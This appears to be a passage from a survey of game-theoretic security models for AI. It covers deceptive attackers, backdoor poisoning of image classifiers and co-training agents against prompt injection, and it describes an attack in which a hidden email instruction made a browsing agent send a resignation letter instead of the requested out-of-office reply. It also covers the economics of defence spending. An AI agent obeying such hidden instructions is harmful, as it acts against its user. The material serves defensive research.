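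Gan and colleagues shift all payoffs so that none is negative, then measure a policy by the share of its payoff against an honest attacker that the defender is sure to keep. They prove that, for a finite list of possible attacker types, an algorithm can find the best policy in time polynomial in the numbers of guards, targets and types. This policy gives every type of attacker a reason to behave honestly. No policy can get more than the maximin payoff from an attacker whose interests really are opposed to the defender's.

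When the list of attacker types is infinite or unknown, they suggest adding some randomness. If an attacker of the type the defender has learned would be indifferent between several targets, the defender steers it to one of them at random, favouring those that hurt the defender least. This makes no difference to an attacker that really is of that type, but an impostor can no longer count on getting the target it wants. They offer this as a heuristic and prove no guarantee for it.

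In randomly generated games, a defender who ignored the deception lost very little until Gan and colleagues added an attacker whose interests were exactly opposed to the defender's to the list of possible types. The defender then lost a great deal, and the best policy sometimes recovered nearly all of the loss. Deception therefore matters most when the defender finds it plausible that it faces such an attacker, which must be common in security.

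*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019), a companion paper on Stackelberg games in general, finds that the best policy is much harder to compute. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can even come close to it when there are many follower types, though the problem is manageable for a small, fixed number. The lie can also help both sides. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a follower who pretends to like cooperation persuades the leader to cooperate, and both do better than if both had defected.

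### Predictable use of the record

An attacker doesn't need a false identity if the defender's use of past data is predictable. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities*, published in August, study an attacker who hits a varying number of targets. In one example the defender has two strategies worth considering, with these payoffs to the defender:

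| | One target attacked | Two targets attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy A | −1/4 | 3/4 |
| Strategy B | 7/12 | 1/2 |

The defender counts past attacks and plays whichever strategy would have done best against them. Strategy A is better if double attacks are more than 10/3 times as common as single ones. The attacker repeats a cycle of 13 rounds, with single attacks in rounds 2, 6 and 10 and double attacks in the other ten.

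Each single attack arrives just after the count has tipped towards A, so the defender gets −1/4. That attack tips the count back to B, and the defender then plays B against three double attacks, for which A would have been better. It earns 4.5 over a cycle, whereas playing either A or B throughout would have earned 6.75. The count returns to balance after every cycle, so the defender keeps losing at least 9/4 in every 13 rounds, or about 0.17 a round, however much data it collects. In another example, with two types of attacker, it loses at least 7/12 in every six rounds.

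In Chen and colleagues' remedy, the defender adds random noise to the counts before choosing a strategy. The attacker may know the method and all past play, but it has to choose its attack before the defender draws the noise. The defender's total shortfall against the best fixed strategy, called *regret*, then grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. They prove that no method can improve on this rate in general. A second method achieves the same rate when the defender sees only how many attacks each target received.

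Low regret does not protect the defender against an impostor, though, because the guarantee assumes that attackers respond according to payoffs the defender knows. In the guard example, a defender who always faces the impostor and plays c = 1/2 has no regret by this measure, because c = 1/2 is the best reply to the type it believes it faces. It still loses twice as much as it would against an honest attacker.

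### Backdoors in training data

Attackers can also tamper with the data a model learns from. This can give the model a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a pattern the attacker chose. A detector with a backdoor could pass its usual tests and still miss any attack that contained the pattern.

*Strategic safeguarding* (Kallas, Le Roux and colleagues, 2024) models backdoors in image-recognition networks as a zero-sum game. The attacker decides how strongly the trigger pattern appears in the training images and later in use. The defender estimates the pattern and decides how strongly to subtract it from incoming images. In some versions, the attacker also chooses what share of the images in one class to corrupt, and the defender chooses how many inputs to clean. The attacker's payoff is its success rate, unless the network's ordinary accuracy falls below a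 minimum, in which case the defender rejects the network and the attacker gets nothing.

A stronger attack gives the defender better evidence. In the model, the defender's estimate mixes the attacker's true pattern with noise, and the weight on the pattern is the share of images corrupted multiplied by the pattern's strength. If the attacker corrupts half of the images at half strength, the estimate is one quarter pattern and three quarters noise. The defender also faces a trade-off, because subtracting a bad estimate damages harmless images. Kallas and colleagues computed the equilibria from simulations and found that full strength is not always best for either side.

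The game is useful as history, but it covers one simple attack and a defence that the researchers themselves call naive. Treating it as zero-sum also leaves out the resources each side uses. The minimum-accuracy rule stops an attacker from ruining the model outright, but not from planting a backdoor that leaves ordinary accuracy intact.

### Hidden instructions and co-training

Agents based on language models face a similar problem while they work. To carry out a task, they read web pages, emails and documents in which an outsider may have hidden instructions. *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, September 2026) models this as a Markov game between the agent and an attacker. The state includes the condition of the agent's tools and what has happened so far, and neither player sees all of it. The agent chooses its messages and actions. The attacker can only write text in certain places that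 the agent will read, but it sees the agent's visible responses and can adapt its next attempt within the same task.

The defender's payoff is 1 if the agent completes the task safely, −0.2 if it stays safe but fails the task, and −1 if the attack succeeds, even if the agent also completes the task. The attacker gets 1 for a successful attack and almost nothing otherwise. The game is not zero-sum because, when the attack fails, only the defender cares whether the agent completes the task. An agent that protects itself by doing nothing therefore gives the defender a negative payoff.

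Training has three stages. The researchers first train an attacker on examples of successful attacks. They then train attacker and defender together by trial and error, with each facing a mixture of current and earlier versions of its opponent. Practising against old attackers keeps the defender from forgetting how to resist them, which is what made Dalvi and colleagues' spam game cycle. Finally, the trained attackers attack two stronger language models, and the defender learns from 5,760 recorded tasks, most of which these models completed safely under attack.

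Zhang and colleagues tested the results on 1,187 tasks with an adaptive attacker, starting from Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model:

| Defender's training | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Against fixed attacks | 31.0% | 46.7% |
| With a co-trained attacker, latest version only | 28.1% | 52.9% |
| With current and earlier attackers | 25.8% | 54.8% |
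| The same, then learning from the recorded tasks | 0.2% | 76.2% |

The defender did not buy its safety by refusing to work. Without any attack, it completed 80.5% of tasks, compared with 77.9% before training.

Co-training alone still let a quarter of the attacks through, and most of the improvement came from the last stage, in which the defender learned from recorded tasks. To test whether the recorded tasks were enough by themselves, Zhang and colleagues ran a comparison with the same teachers and the same amount of data. An untrained defender that learned from tasks recorded under fixed attacks still fell for 15% of adaptive attacks. Using the co-trained attackers to produce the recordings cut this to 6%, starting from the co-trained defender cut it to 9%, and doing both cut it to 0.25%. But one of the teachers, GLM-5.2-Thinking, fell for only 0.4% of the attacks without any of this training,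 and completed more tasks safely than the final defender. The method therefore gives a small model about the same resistance as a much stronger one.

Attackers did better with more attempts. When four of the stored attackers made two attempts each, at least one attempt succeeded on 5% of the tasks, up from 0.25% for a single attempt. The higher figure is more relevant to security because an intruder may need only one success. The researchers also froze the defender and kept training an attacker against it. The attacker's success rate peaked at 0.6% of the attempts that reached the agent. On AgentLAB, an outside test, attacks still succeeded 14% of the time, down from 37%. The attacker and defender started from the same base model, so an attacker built on a different one might find weaknesses that this pair shares.

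### Evidence from the opponent

In all these games the defence relies on evidence from its opponent, whether a message, a choice of target or a line in a document. It helps if the attacker has to give something up to produce false evidence. The cut-off of 59 works because the attacker loses more by disguising itself than it gains, and Gan and colleagues' policy works because the impostor has to attack a target it doesn't want. Better statistics alone won't solve the problem, because the opponent can respond to them.

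The other protection is evidence that the attacker cannot tamper with. Zhang and colleagues used independent programs to check what the agent had done and whether the task was complete, so a hidden instruction could not produce a good score through persuasive wording. Dalvi and colleagues' corrected filter also depends on such evidence, since it starts from training data that the spammer has not altered. A security team that retrains its detector on last month's traffic has no such guarantee unless it keeps some records that intruders could not have reached.

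## How much should a defender invest in AI when the attacker invests too?

In the games so far, the defender already has its AI model and decides how to use it. Companies and attackers also have to decide how much to spend on AI. Economists first studied security spending against a threat that doesn't respond, and later models build on that case.

### A threat that stays the same

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, model a firm that protects one set of information, such as a customer list. Let v be the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra, and S(z, v) the probability once it has spent z. L is the loss from a breach multiplied by the probability that anyone attacks. The firm chooses z to maximise

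[v − S(z, v)] L − z

so it should keep spending until another dollar reduces the expected loss by only a dollar.

Gordon and Loeb use two families of breach function, S = v/(αz + 1)^β and S = v^(αz + 1), where α and β measure how productive the spending is. In the first family, with β = 1, α = 0.00001 and L = $400,000, a firm should spend $100,000 if an attack is certain to succeed without extra spending (v = 1). That is 25% of the expected loss, and it cuts that loss in half. If v is 50%, the firm should spend about $41,000, or 21% of its $200,000 expected loss. For both families, Gordon and Loeb prove that the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of vL, the expected loss without extra spending.

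The rule comes from diminishing returns. Suppose each further dollar cuts the remaining breach probability, S, by a smaller percentage than the one before. At the best level of spending, the last dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar, so it cuts S by the fraction 1/(SL). Every earlier dollar cut S by at least that fraction, so ln(v/S) ≥ z/(SL). If x = S/v is the share of the vulnerability that remains, this becomes z ≤ vL · x ln(1/x). Since x ln(1/x) is at most 1/e, z is at most vL/e. According to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov extended the rule to many other breach functions, while Willemson and Hausken found cases outside Lelarge's assumptions where it fails.

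Fixed costs can also push the best level of spending above Gordon and Loeb's limit of about 37% of the expected loss. If the firm in the first example has to pay $60,000 before any protection works, its best total spending is $160,000, or 40% of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb also assume that the firm cares only about average losses, so they exclude catastrophes. Even ordinary losses are easy to underestimate. *Who Pays?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a data breach cost the credit firm Equifax $221.5 million in the short term, plus $575–700 million in legal settlements and at least $1 billion in court-ordered security improvements.

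When an attacker chooses its effort, it is wrong to assume that the firm's spending changes how often attacks succeed but not how often they come.

### An attacker who can keep trying

Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, add such an attacker, adapting a Cold War model of weapons deployment. The defender moves first and brings the chance that a single attempt succeeds down to s. The attacker sees s and makes y attempts at a cost of c each. It gains G if at least one succeeds, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − s)^y. Attacking isn't worthwhile at all once s falls to

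s_P = 1 − e^(−c/G)

which is close to c/G when attempts are cheap. Ebel and Mitra call the cost of reaching this point the *price of deterrence*.

In one of their examples, the attacker's gain and the defender's loss are both 10, an attempt costs 1, and s = 0.75/(1 + z) after the defender has spent z:

| Defender spends | Chance per attempt | Attempts | Chance of a breach | Defender's total cost |
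|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 1.9 | 93% | 9.3 |
| 1.74 | 27% | 3.6 | 69% | 8.6 |
| 4 | 15% | 3.0 | 38% | 7.8 |
| 6.88 | 9.5% | 0 | 0% | 6.9 |

Under Gordon and Loeb's model, the defender would spend 1.74, because the model assumes a single attempt. The attacker responds with nearly twice as many attempts as it would make against an undefended system, since one or two are no longer enough. Its effort falls only when the defender spends more than about 2.15. The defender does best to spend 6.88, the amount needed to deter the attacker, which is about three quarters of its expected loss with no spending. The 37% rule fails because returns no longer diminish. The last part of the spending has the largest proportional effect because it ends the attacks.

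Ebel and Mitra show that the defender always chooses either full deterrence ("all in"), a partial defence ("some") or nothing ("none"), and may switch abruptly between them. In one example, with $100,000 at stake for each side and attack attempts costing $10,000, the defender spends about $90,000 when the initial vulnerability is 79% and nothing when it is 81%.

Cheaper attacks can cause the same switch. In the example with a loss of 10, if AI halves the cost of an attempt, the spending needed to deter the attacker rises from 6.88 to 14.4, which is more than the loss. Partial defence would also cost more than it saves, so the defender's best choice is to spend nothing and suffer a breach 96% of the time.

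That result assumes that an attacker whose attempt fails loses only what it spent on the attempt. Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* notes that each attempt also risks alerting the defender, who may then block that method permanently, so attackers have less reason to scale up. In Ebel and Mitra's model, this risk would act like a higher cost per attempt, and the defender could spend less to deter attacks.

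### Bono's contest between two AI budgets

Ebel and Mitra's attacker buys more attempts of the same quality. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, lets it buy AI that changes the odds. The defender buys d units of AI at a cost of c_d each, and the attacker buys a units at c_a each. The breach probability is

q = q₀h(a) / [q₀h(a) + (1 − q₀)(1 + δ(a)ds)]

Here q₀ is the probability of a breach before either side has AI, and s scales the defence by how much useful data it can draw on. The odds of a breach are the baseline odds q₀/(1 − q₀), multiplied by h(a) and divided by 1 + δ(a)ds.

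Attacker AI makes attacks stronger, so h(a) rises from 1, though each further unit of AI adds less. It also makes the defender's AI less effective, so δ(a) falls from its starting value δ₀. For example, if the defender is good at detection, the attacker puts its AI into evasion. Bono calls the lost share of effectiveness the *adversarial discount*. The attacker gains B from a breach and the defender loses V.

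Suppose q₀ is 0.2, V is 100, and c_d and δ₀s are both 1. Write Φ for the bottom line of the formula. Another unit of defence lowers q by q₀(1 − q₀)hδs/Φ², and the defender should keep buying until V times this equals c_d. That gives

Φ² = V q₀(1 − q₀) h δ s / c_d

Without attacker AI, Φ² is 16 and Φ is 4. The breach probability is then 0.2/4 = 5%, and since Φ is also 0.2 + 0.8(1 + d), the defender buys 3.75 units. If attacker AI multiplies attack strength by 1.5 and halves the defence's effectiveness, Φ² falls to 12. Each channel alone would do less:

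| Attacker AI | Defender buys | Breaches | Defender's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.75 | 5.0% | 8.8 |
| Attacks 1.5 times as strong | 4.7 | 6.1% | 10.9 |
| Defence half as effective | 4.6 | 7.1% | 11.6 |
| Both | 5.9 | 8.7% | 14.6 |

In the last row, where h/δ is 3, the defender spends 58% more and still suffers 73% more breaches. When the defender responds as well as it can, the breach probability is proportional to the square root of h/δ.

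For any fixed amount of attacker AI, Bono's formula belongs to Gordon and Loeb's first family with β = 1, where optimal spending is at most 25% of the expected loss. The 5.9 units are within this cap, at 22% of the 27.3 that an undefended company would now expect to lose. A company that still used the old expected loss of 20 would stop at 5 units, which is too few.

A defender doesn't always buy more AI when the attacker uses more, although it does in the cases that Bono plots. With attacks 1.5 times as strong, the defender's spending on AI peaks at 6.8 units, when its AI retains a fifth of its effectiveness. If its AI retains less than about 5%, the defender buys none.

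### Why defence can attract attacker AI

To see how the attacker's incentive changes, suppose that h(a) = 1 + a/(1 + a) and δ(a) = 1/(1 + a). These functions fit Bono's assumptions, and at one unit of attacker AI they give the 1.5 and the one half used above. The breach probability simplifies to (1 + 2a)/(5 + 6a + 4d). For an attacker who already has one unit, a little more AI adds this much to the breach probability, measured per unit:

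| Defender's AI | Breaches | Attacker's return to more AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.3% | 3.3 points |
| 1.75 | 16.7% | 5.6 points |
| 5.9 | 8.7% | 4.3 points |
| 20 | 3.3% | 2.0 points |

Against an undefended company, attacker AI can only strengthen attacks. Once the company also uses AI, the attacker's AI can weaken the defence too, so the attacker's return on AI rises. When the defence is very strong, breaches are so rare that even a large proportional increase adds few, and the return falls again. Bono suggests that the arms race began when defenders had enough AI to be worth undermining, because until then the high fixed cost of adopting AI had kept attackers on conventional methods.

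Bono compares the two sides with the *arms race ratio* R, the effect of another unit of attacker AI on the breach probability divided by the effect of another unit of defender AI:

R = h′(1 + δds)/(hδs) + |δ′|d/δ

The first term comes from stronger attacks, and the second, the *erosion premium*, comes from weaker defences. Before either side has AI, R is h′(0)/(δ₀s). If this is below 1, the first unit does more for the defender than for the attacker. Both terms grow with d, so a defender who starts with an advantage can lose it by investing.

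At an equilibrium where both sides buy AI, the last unit each side buys is worth exactly what it costs. That unit changes the breach probability by c_a/B for the attacker and c_d/V for the defender, so R must equal (c_a/B)/(c_d/V), whatever the technology. R therefore shouldn't be read as a score at such an equilibrium. Bono describes a steep discount as leading to an equilibrium with a high R, but these conditions rule out the discount as the cause of the high R. A steeper discount changes how much AI each side buys and how many breaches occur.

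### Who moves first?

Bono sets out to prove that there is at most one Nash equilibrium in which both sides buy AI. In a Nash equilibrium, each side takes the other's spending as given. But the proof substitutes the defender's best response into the attacker's payoff and then finds the attacker's best choice, so the attacker expects the defender to react to whatever it buys. The proof therefore solves a Stackelberg game in which the attacker commits first.

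The difference shows in the attacker's conditions for its best spending. In the example they are

both at once: B[0.1/√(1 + 2a) − 0.015] = c_a

attacker first: B[0.05/√(1 + 2a)] = c_a

Set c_a to 1 and B to 23.4, which makes one unit of attacker AI and 5.9 units of defender AI the Nash equilibrium. The order of moves then matters a great deal:

| Order of moves | Attacker's AI | Defender's AI | Breaches | Defender's total cost | Attacker's net gain |
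|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at once | 1.00 | 5.9 | 8.7% | 14.6 | 1.03 |
| Attacker first | 0.18 | 4.3 | 5.9% | 10.2 | 1.18 |
| Defender first | 0 | 9.6 | 2.3% | 11.9 | 0.54 |

An attacker who moves first buys less AI, because buying more would prompt the defender to buy more too. Both sides then do better than when they choose at the same time. A defender who moves first buys enough AI to make the attacker's AI unprofitable, much as Ebel and Mitra's defender pays to deter the attacker. Bono's formula for the attacker's best spending therefore doesn't describe the game he says he is modelling, where the attacker buys more than five times as much as the formula gives.

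His conclusion survives, however. The correct step is to find the attacker's condition with d held fixed, and only then to insert the defender's response d*(a). The result is

R(d*(a), a) = c_a V / (B c_d)

The right side is a constant. If the left side always falls as a increases, the two can be equal only once. Bono assumes that h″ is negative and that f = √(h/δ) is strictly concave, meaning that it rises ever more slowly. Wherever the defender buys any AI, these assumptions put an upper limit on the slope of s times the left side:

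(1/δ)[h″/h − ½(h′/h − |δ′|/δ)²] − 2q₀(f′)²/(1 − q₀)

Every term is negative or zero, and the first is strictly negative, so the left side falls. Under Bono's conditions, there is at most one equilibrium in which both sides buy AI. Like his proof, this one does not cover equilibria in which one side buys none.

### Does the arms race settle down?

Bono's second result concerns two sides that start away from equilibrium. Each side continuously moves its spending towards its best response to the other's current spending. If there is exactly one equilibrium and the best responses are bounded, spending converges to it from any starting point.

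The defender never spends more than V and the attacker never spends more than B, so the two spending levels trace a path through a bounded region of the plane. Because each side adjusts its spending towards its target, any patch of that region shrinks as its points move along their paths. A repeating cycle would enclose a patch whose area stayed the same, so no cycle is possible. A bounded path in the plane that can't cycle has to settle at a resting point.

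Under these conditions, a defender who invests late eventually reaches the same state as one who invests early, but suffers more breaches along the way, which can be expensive.

The condition of exactly one equilibrium matters because a moderate fixed cost of adopting AI can leave no equilibrium in which both sides make a definite choice. Suppose the attacker in the example must pay 0.3 to start using AI. If the defender buys 5.9 units, the attacker gains only 0.21 from AI before the fixed cost, so it stops using AI. The defender then needs only 3.75 units, but against that defence AI is worth 0.56 to the attacker, so the attacker adopts it again. Bono takes the fixed cost to be close to zero today, which would remove the problem. A near-zero cost seems about right for attackers who rent their tools.

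### Does cheaper AI favour the defender?

Garg and Dev (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Economics of Cyberattacks*, argue that AI will narrow the gap between attackers and defenders, whichever side has the advantage now. In the first of two situations they consider, an attacker sends deceptive emails to all of a company's staff and needs only one person to click. With 100 employees who each have a 2% chance of clicking, the attacker gets in 87% of the time. Better emails that double the click rate raise this only to 98%, while a filter that halves the click rate cuts it to 63%.

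In the second situation, the company's zero-trust system forces the attacker to succeed at several steps in a row. An attacker with a 60% chance at each of five steps gets through 8% of the time. If AI raises each chance to 80%, the attacker gets through 33% of the time, whereas defensive AI that cuts each chance to 40% lowers the attacker's overall success rate by only 7 points. The side that is behind gains more from AI in both situations.

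Garg and Dev call this a hypothesis and don't model it formally. The arithmetic supports it as long as only one side gets AI at a time. If AI-written emails double the click rate and AI filters halve it, the rate is back at 2% and the attacker still gets in 87% of the time. In Bono's formula, too, doubling both attack strength and the defence's term 1 + δds leaves the odds of a breach unchanged. AI helps the weaker side only if it improves that side's odds more than it improves the other's.

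Bono counts Garg and Dev alongside Chad Heitzenrater, whose 2025 RAND paper is called *The Winning Economics of Cybersecurity in an Age of Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. On Bono's reading, both argue that AI may reduce the attacker's advantage under the right conditions, which in his model means little erosion and well-shared signals. Prices matter as well, as the example shows when the cost of a unit of AI falls by half:

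| Price of AI halves for | Attacker buys | Defender buys | Breaches | Defender's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.0 | 5.9 | 8.7% | 14.6 |
| The defender | 0.5 | 8.0 | 5.0% | 9.0 |
| The attacker | 3.3 | 7.6 | 13.7% | 21.3 |
| Both | 2.5 | 12.3 | 8.7% | 14.8 |

If the price of AI halves for both sides, each buys about twice as much and the breach probability doesn't change. As long as both sides buy AI, that probability depends only on the ratio of V/c_d to B/c_a for a given defence effectiveness δ₀s. A general fall in the price of AI therefore favours neither side, at least with these functions. A larger δ₀s has the same effect on the breach probability as a lower price for the defender.

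The result depends even more on whether attackers can wear down defensive AI. If attacker AI strengthened attacks as before but left δ at 1, the attacker would buy only 0.04 units instead of 1, and breaches would be 5.1% instead of 8.7%. Almost all the damage in the example therefore comes from erosion. The earlier games about spam filters and flooded operators give reasons to expect some erosion, but Bono doesn't estimate its size from data. He argues that defenders who use AI to attack their own systems can reduce erosion but not eliminate it, because they have to fix flaws without disrupting the business.

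CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, expects the most capable AI to need so much computing power that defenders may be unable to afford it across their whole attack surface, while attackers can still afford it for the part they choose to attack. This would make effective defence more expensive relative to attack. Tests described in RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* suggest that the attacker's cost of entry is falling too, since Claude Code, a coding agent, can write and run attack scripts for people who couldn't do so themselves. In one case, an AI model built on a different model's progress, which saved time and money.

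Defensive AI is also worth more to some companies than to others. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) finds that firms whose security lags behind their peers' face a large rise in attacks and get only limited help from better AI defences. In Bono's terms they have a low δ₀s, so the model predicts more breaches for them even if they pay the same prices as other firms. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) offers a more hopeful long-run view, in which continuous AI-driven defence and better system design could shift the balance towards defenders, provided that investment and coordination continue.

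## When does finding and repairing an AI system's weaknesses deter attackers?

Bono's formula treats the defender's AI as a quantity that attackers can wear down. The defender can also look for attacks that work against its own AI and repair the faults they exploit. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes this process for an AI agent that uses a web browser. OpenAI trained a language model to attack the agent with hidden instructions, rehearsing each attempt in a simulator. In one successful attack, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but an email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI then used the attack to harden the agent.

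In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (October 2026), Majumdar and Chavan ask when repeatedly finding and repairing weaknesses protects a system well enough, and when it is worth paying for.

### How long it takes to close every weakness

An attack here means anything an attacker could put in front of the AI system, such as a prompt, a conversation or a document, together with the tools the system can use at the time. Suppose that N attacks are possible and that the defender tests the system in rounds. Majumdar and Chavan make three assumptions:

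- In every round, the defender has at least a chance e of finding each attack that still works, whatever happened in earlier rounds.
- The defender repairs every weakness it finds before the next round.
- Later updates never undo an earlier repair.

Any one attack then survives a round with probability at most 1 − e, and t rounds with probability at most (1 − e)^t. The chance that at least one of the N attacks survives can't be larger than the sum of their separate chances, so

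P(any weakness remains after t rounds) ≤ N(1 − e)^t

Adding the chances in this way doesn't require the defender's discoveries to be independent. With 1,000 attacks and a 1% chance of finding each one per round, the bound falls below 5% after about 990 rounds. Closing all the attacks takes at most 787 rounds on average.

A thousand times as many attacks would raise the number of rounds from 990 to only about 1,670, while halving the chance of finding each attack would raise it to almost 2,000. In practice, a defender with a fixed testing budget is less likely to find any particular attack when there are more of them. If the defender tries one of the 1,000 attacks at random in each round, it needs about 7,500 rounds on average to find them all, including 1,000 for the last one.

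One repair often stops several related attacks. If the 1,000 attacks fall into 100 families of ten, and finding one attack lets the defender stop its whole family, the average time to stop all 1,000 drops from 7,500 rounds to about 520.

The defender can still eventually find every weakness if the chance of discovery shrinks over time, as long as it does not shrink too fast. Suppose the defender's chance of finding a weakness in round t is 1/t, starting from the second round. The weakness is still open after round n with probability 1/n, which goes to zero. If the chance is 1/t² instead, on average half of all weaknesses stay open for ever. A testing team can therefore leave some weaknesses open permanently if its chance of looking in the right places falls too quickly.

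### When new attacks keep appearing

As AI systems gain tools and accept longer inputs, new attacks become possible. Majumdar and Chavan prove that the defender will eventually close each attack, with probability 1, if it keeps a lasting chance of finding that attack. This is eventual coverage. Complete coverage means that no weakness is open at a given moment, and a growing system may never have it.

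Suppose one new attack becomes possible in every round and works at first, and the defender has a 1% chance per round of finding and closing each open attack. The defender then has a 95% chance of closing any given attack within 299 rounds. But about 100 attacks are open at any time, always including the newest, and an attacker needs only one.

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that no fixed set of guardrails can block every harmful prompt. His proof seems to show only that a checker can't prove certain statements about the length of the shortest program that produces a given prompt, which doesn't mean that the prompt gets past a filter. A filter that refuses everything blocks all harmful prompts, so the difficulty is blocking them while letting harmless ones through. He argues more convincingly that current systems accept such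 long inputs that nobody could test them all. He recommends that defenders keep searching for new attacks and updating their rules, which is the process Majumdar and Chavan model.

In *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) add attackers who gather around each weakness until the defender patches it. The defender's rate of finding weaknesses and its spare patching capacity (the patching rate minus the rate at which new weaknesses arrive) must both stay above the rate at which the number of attackers grows. Otherwise the few weaknesses that stay open for a long time attract so many attackers that the expected number of exploits per weakness is infinite.

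Equal gains from AI on both sides can break this condition. Suppose each attacker attracts others at a rate of 2 a week and leaves at a rate of 1.5, so their number grows at a rate of 0.5. The defender finds weaknesses at a rate of 1 and can patch 3 a week while 2.2 new ones arrive, which leaves spare capacity of 0.8. If AI doubles the rates of attracting, finding and patching, attackers grow at a rate of 2.5. Spare patching capacity rises to 3.8, but the finding rate rises only to 2, which is below the attackers' growth rate, so the defender loses control. The expected number of attackers stays finite if they lose interest in a weakness over time, a case Cosandal and colleagues also model.

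OpenAI expects that nobody will ever fully solve the problem of hidden instructions, and says it aims to make attacks harder and more costly. A defender with unrepaired weaknesses can still be safe if searching for them would cost attackers more than they would gain.

### The race for one weakness

Majumdar and Chavan model this as a Stackelberg game over a single weakness. The defender moves first and pays for two capabilities. One is the rate m at which it finds and closes the weakness before anyone exploits it. The other is the rate μ at which it repairs the system after a break-in, so a break-in lasts 1/μ on average. The attacker sees both rates and chooses its search effort a, at a cost of c per unit. It finds the weakness at rate ra, where r measures how productive its search is, and gains v per unit of time until the repair. The attacker wins the race with probability ra/(ra + m),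 so its payoff is

(v/μ) × ra/(ra + m) − ca

The first bit of effort brings in vr/(mμ) per unit and costs c. Each further unit brings in less, so the attacker stays away altogether when

mμ ≥ θ, where θ = vr/c

When mμ, the product of the finding and repair rates, is below the threshold θ, the break-in probability is 1 − √(mμ/θ). Doubling either rate therefore has the same deterrent effect. Faster finding lowers the attacker's chance of winning, while faster repair reduces what the attacker gains from a win.

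Let k_m and k_μ be the prices of raising m and μ by one unit. The defender deters attackers most cheaply by choosing m = √(k_μθ/k_m) and μ = θ/m, which makes k_m × m equal to k_μ × μ. If one of these values is below the defender's current rate, the defender leaves that rate unchanged and raises only the other.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) describes a related race over several weaknesses, in which an AI lab moves first by deciding how to release its model.

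### Five ways to spend

The defender wants to minimise its spending plus its expected loss, which is L for each unit of time that an intruder has access. Majumdar and Chavan find five possible outcomes. The defender may pay for neither capability, for finding only, for repair only, or for both while attacks continue, or it may pay for full deterrence. In their numerical study, both rates start at 1, θ is 4 and L is 8. They solved the game for 25,921 combinations of the two prices, and all five outcomes appeared. These prices give an example of each:

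| Price of finding | Price of repair | Defender pays for | Chance of a break-in | Expected time with an intruder | Defender's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 7 | Neither | 50% | 0.50 | 4.00 |
| 1.5 | 6 | Finding | 33% | 0.33 | 3.83 |
| 2.5 | 2 | Repair | 36% | 0.22 | 3.03 |
| 1.5 | 2 | Both | 33% | 0.20 | 3.03 |
| 0.75 | 2 | Deterrence | 0% | 0 | 2.15 |

When finding costs 1.5 per unit and repair costs 2, the defender pays for both and still suffers a break-in one time in three. Its total cost, including losses from break-ins, is 3.03. Deterring the attacker would cost 3.43, which is less than the 4.00 the defender would lose by spending nothing. But the last unit of finding needed for deterrence would save only 1, and the last unit of repair only 1.33, so the defender does better to stop short of deterrence.

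Ebel and Mitra's defender could switch abruptly between full deterrence and doing nothing. Here the best choice changes gradually, because the expected loss shrinks smoothly to zero and each further unit saves less. With these numbers, deterrence is the best choice if finding costs at most 1 or repair costs at most 0.25. In general, the limit on the cost of finding is Lc/(2vr). If AI halves the attacker's cost of searching, this limit also halves.

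Cheaper repair can shorten break-ins without making them rarer. Keep the price of finding at 1.5 and let the price of repair fall from 5 to 2. The defender raises its repair rate from 1.03 to 1.63 and lowers its finding rate from 1.72 to 1.09. The expected time with an intruder falls from 0.32 to 0.20, but the chance of a break-in stays at one third. This happens because the saving from another unit of finding depends on the break-in probability p and not on how the defender reached it:

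saving = L / (2θ(1 − p))

The defender adjusts its finding rate until this equals the price of finding, which fixes p at one third. The result holds only while the defender pays for both finding and repair. Once the price of repair drops below about 1.7, the defender has no extra spending on finding left to cut, so further price drops do make break-ins less likely. At a price of 1, the probability of a break-in is 25%.

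Majumdar and Chavan also varied the attacker's cost, with the defender's prices at 0.6 for finding and 1.2 for repair. When a unit of search effort costs the attacker 0.6, deterrence costs the defender 2.58 and is barely worthwhile. When it costs the attacker 0.125, the defender spends all its extra money on repair and accepts a 73% chance of a break-in. Its total cost is then 4.10, compared with 6.57 if it can pay only for finding. Against very cheap attacks, a defender in this game does best by removing intruders quickly.

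Majumdar and Chavan's numbers are illustrative and not fitted to real attacks. Their simulations of the race matched the formulas closely, which checks the algebra but provides little evidence about security. The attacker also has to know both of the defender's rates before choosing its effort.

However, testers can measure part of θ. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the cost of reliably breaking a model's safeguards varied more than a hundredfold among four leading models. The British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. In the game, a 40-fold fall in r lowers θ by the same factor. But testers still got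 past every system, and several hours is little work for an attacker with a lot to gain.

### Do the repairs work, and do they last?

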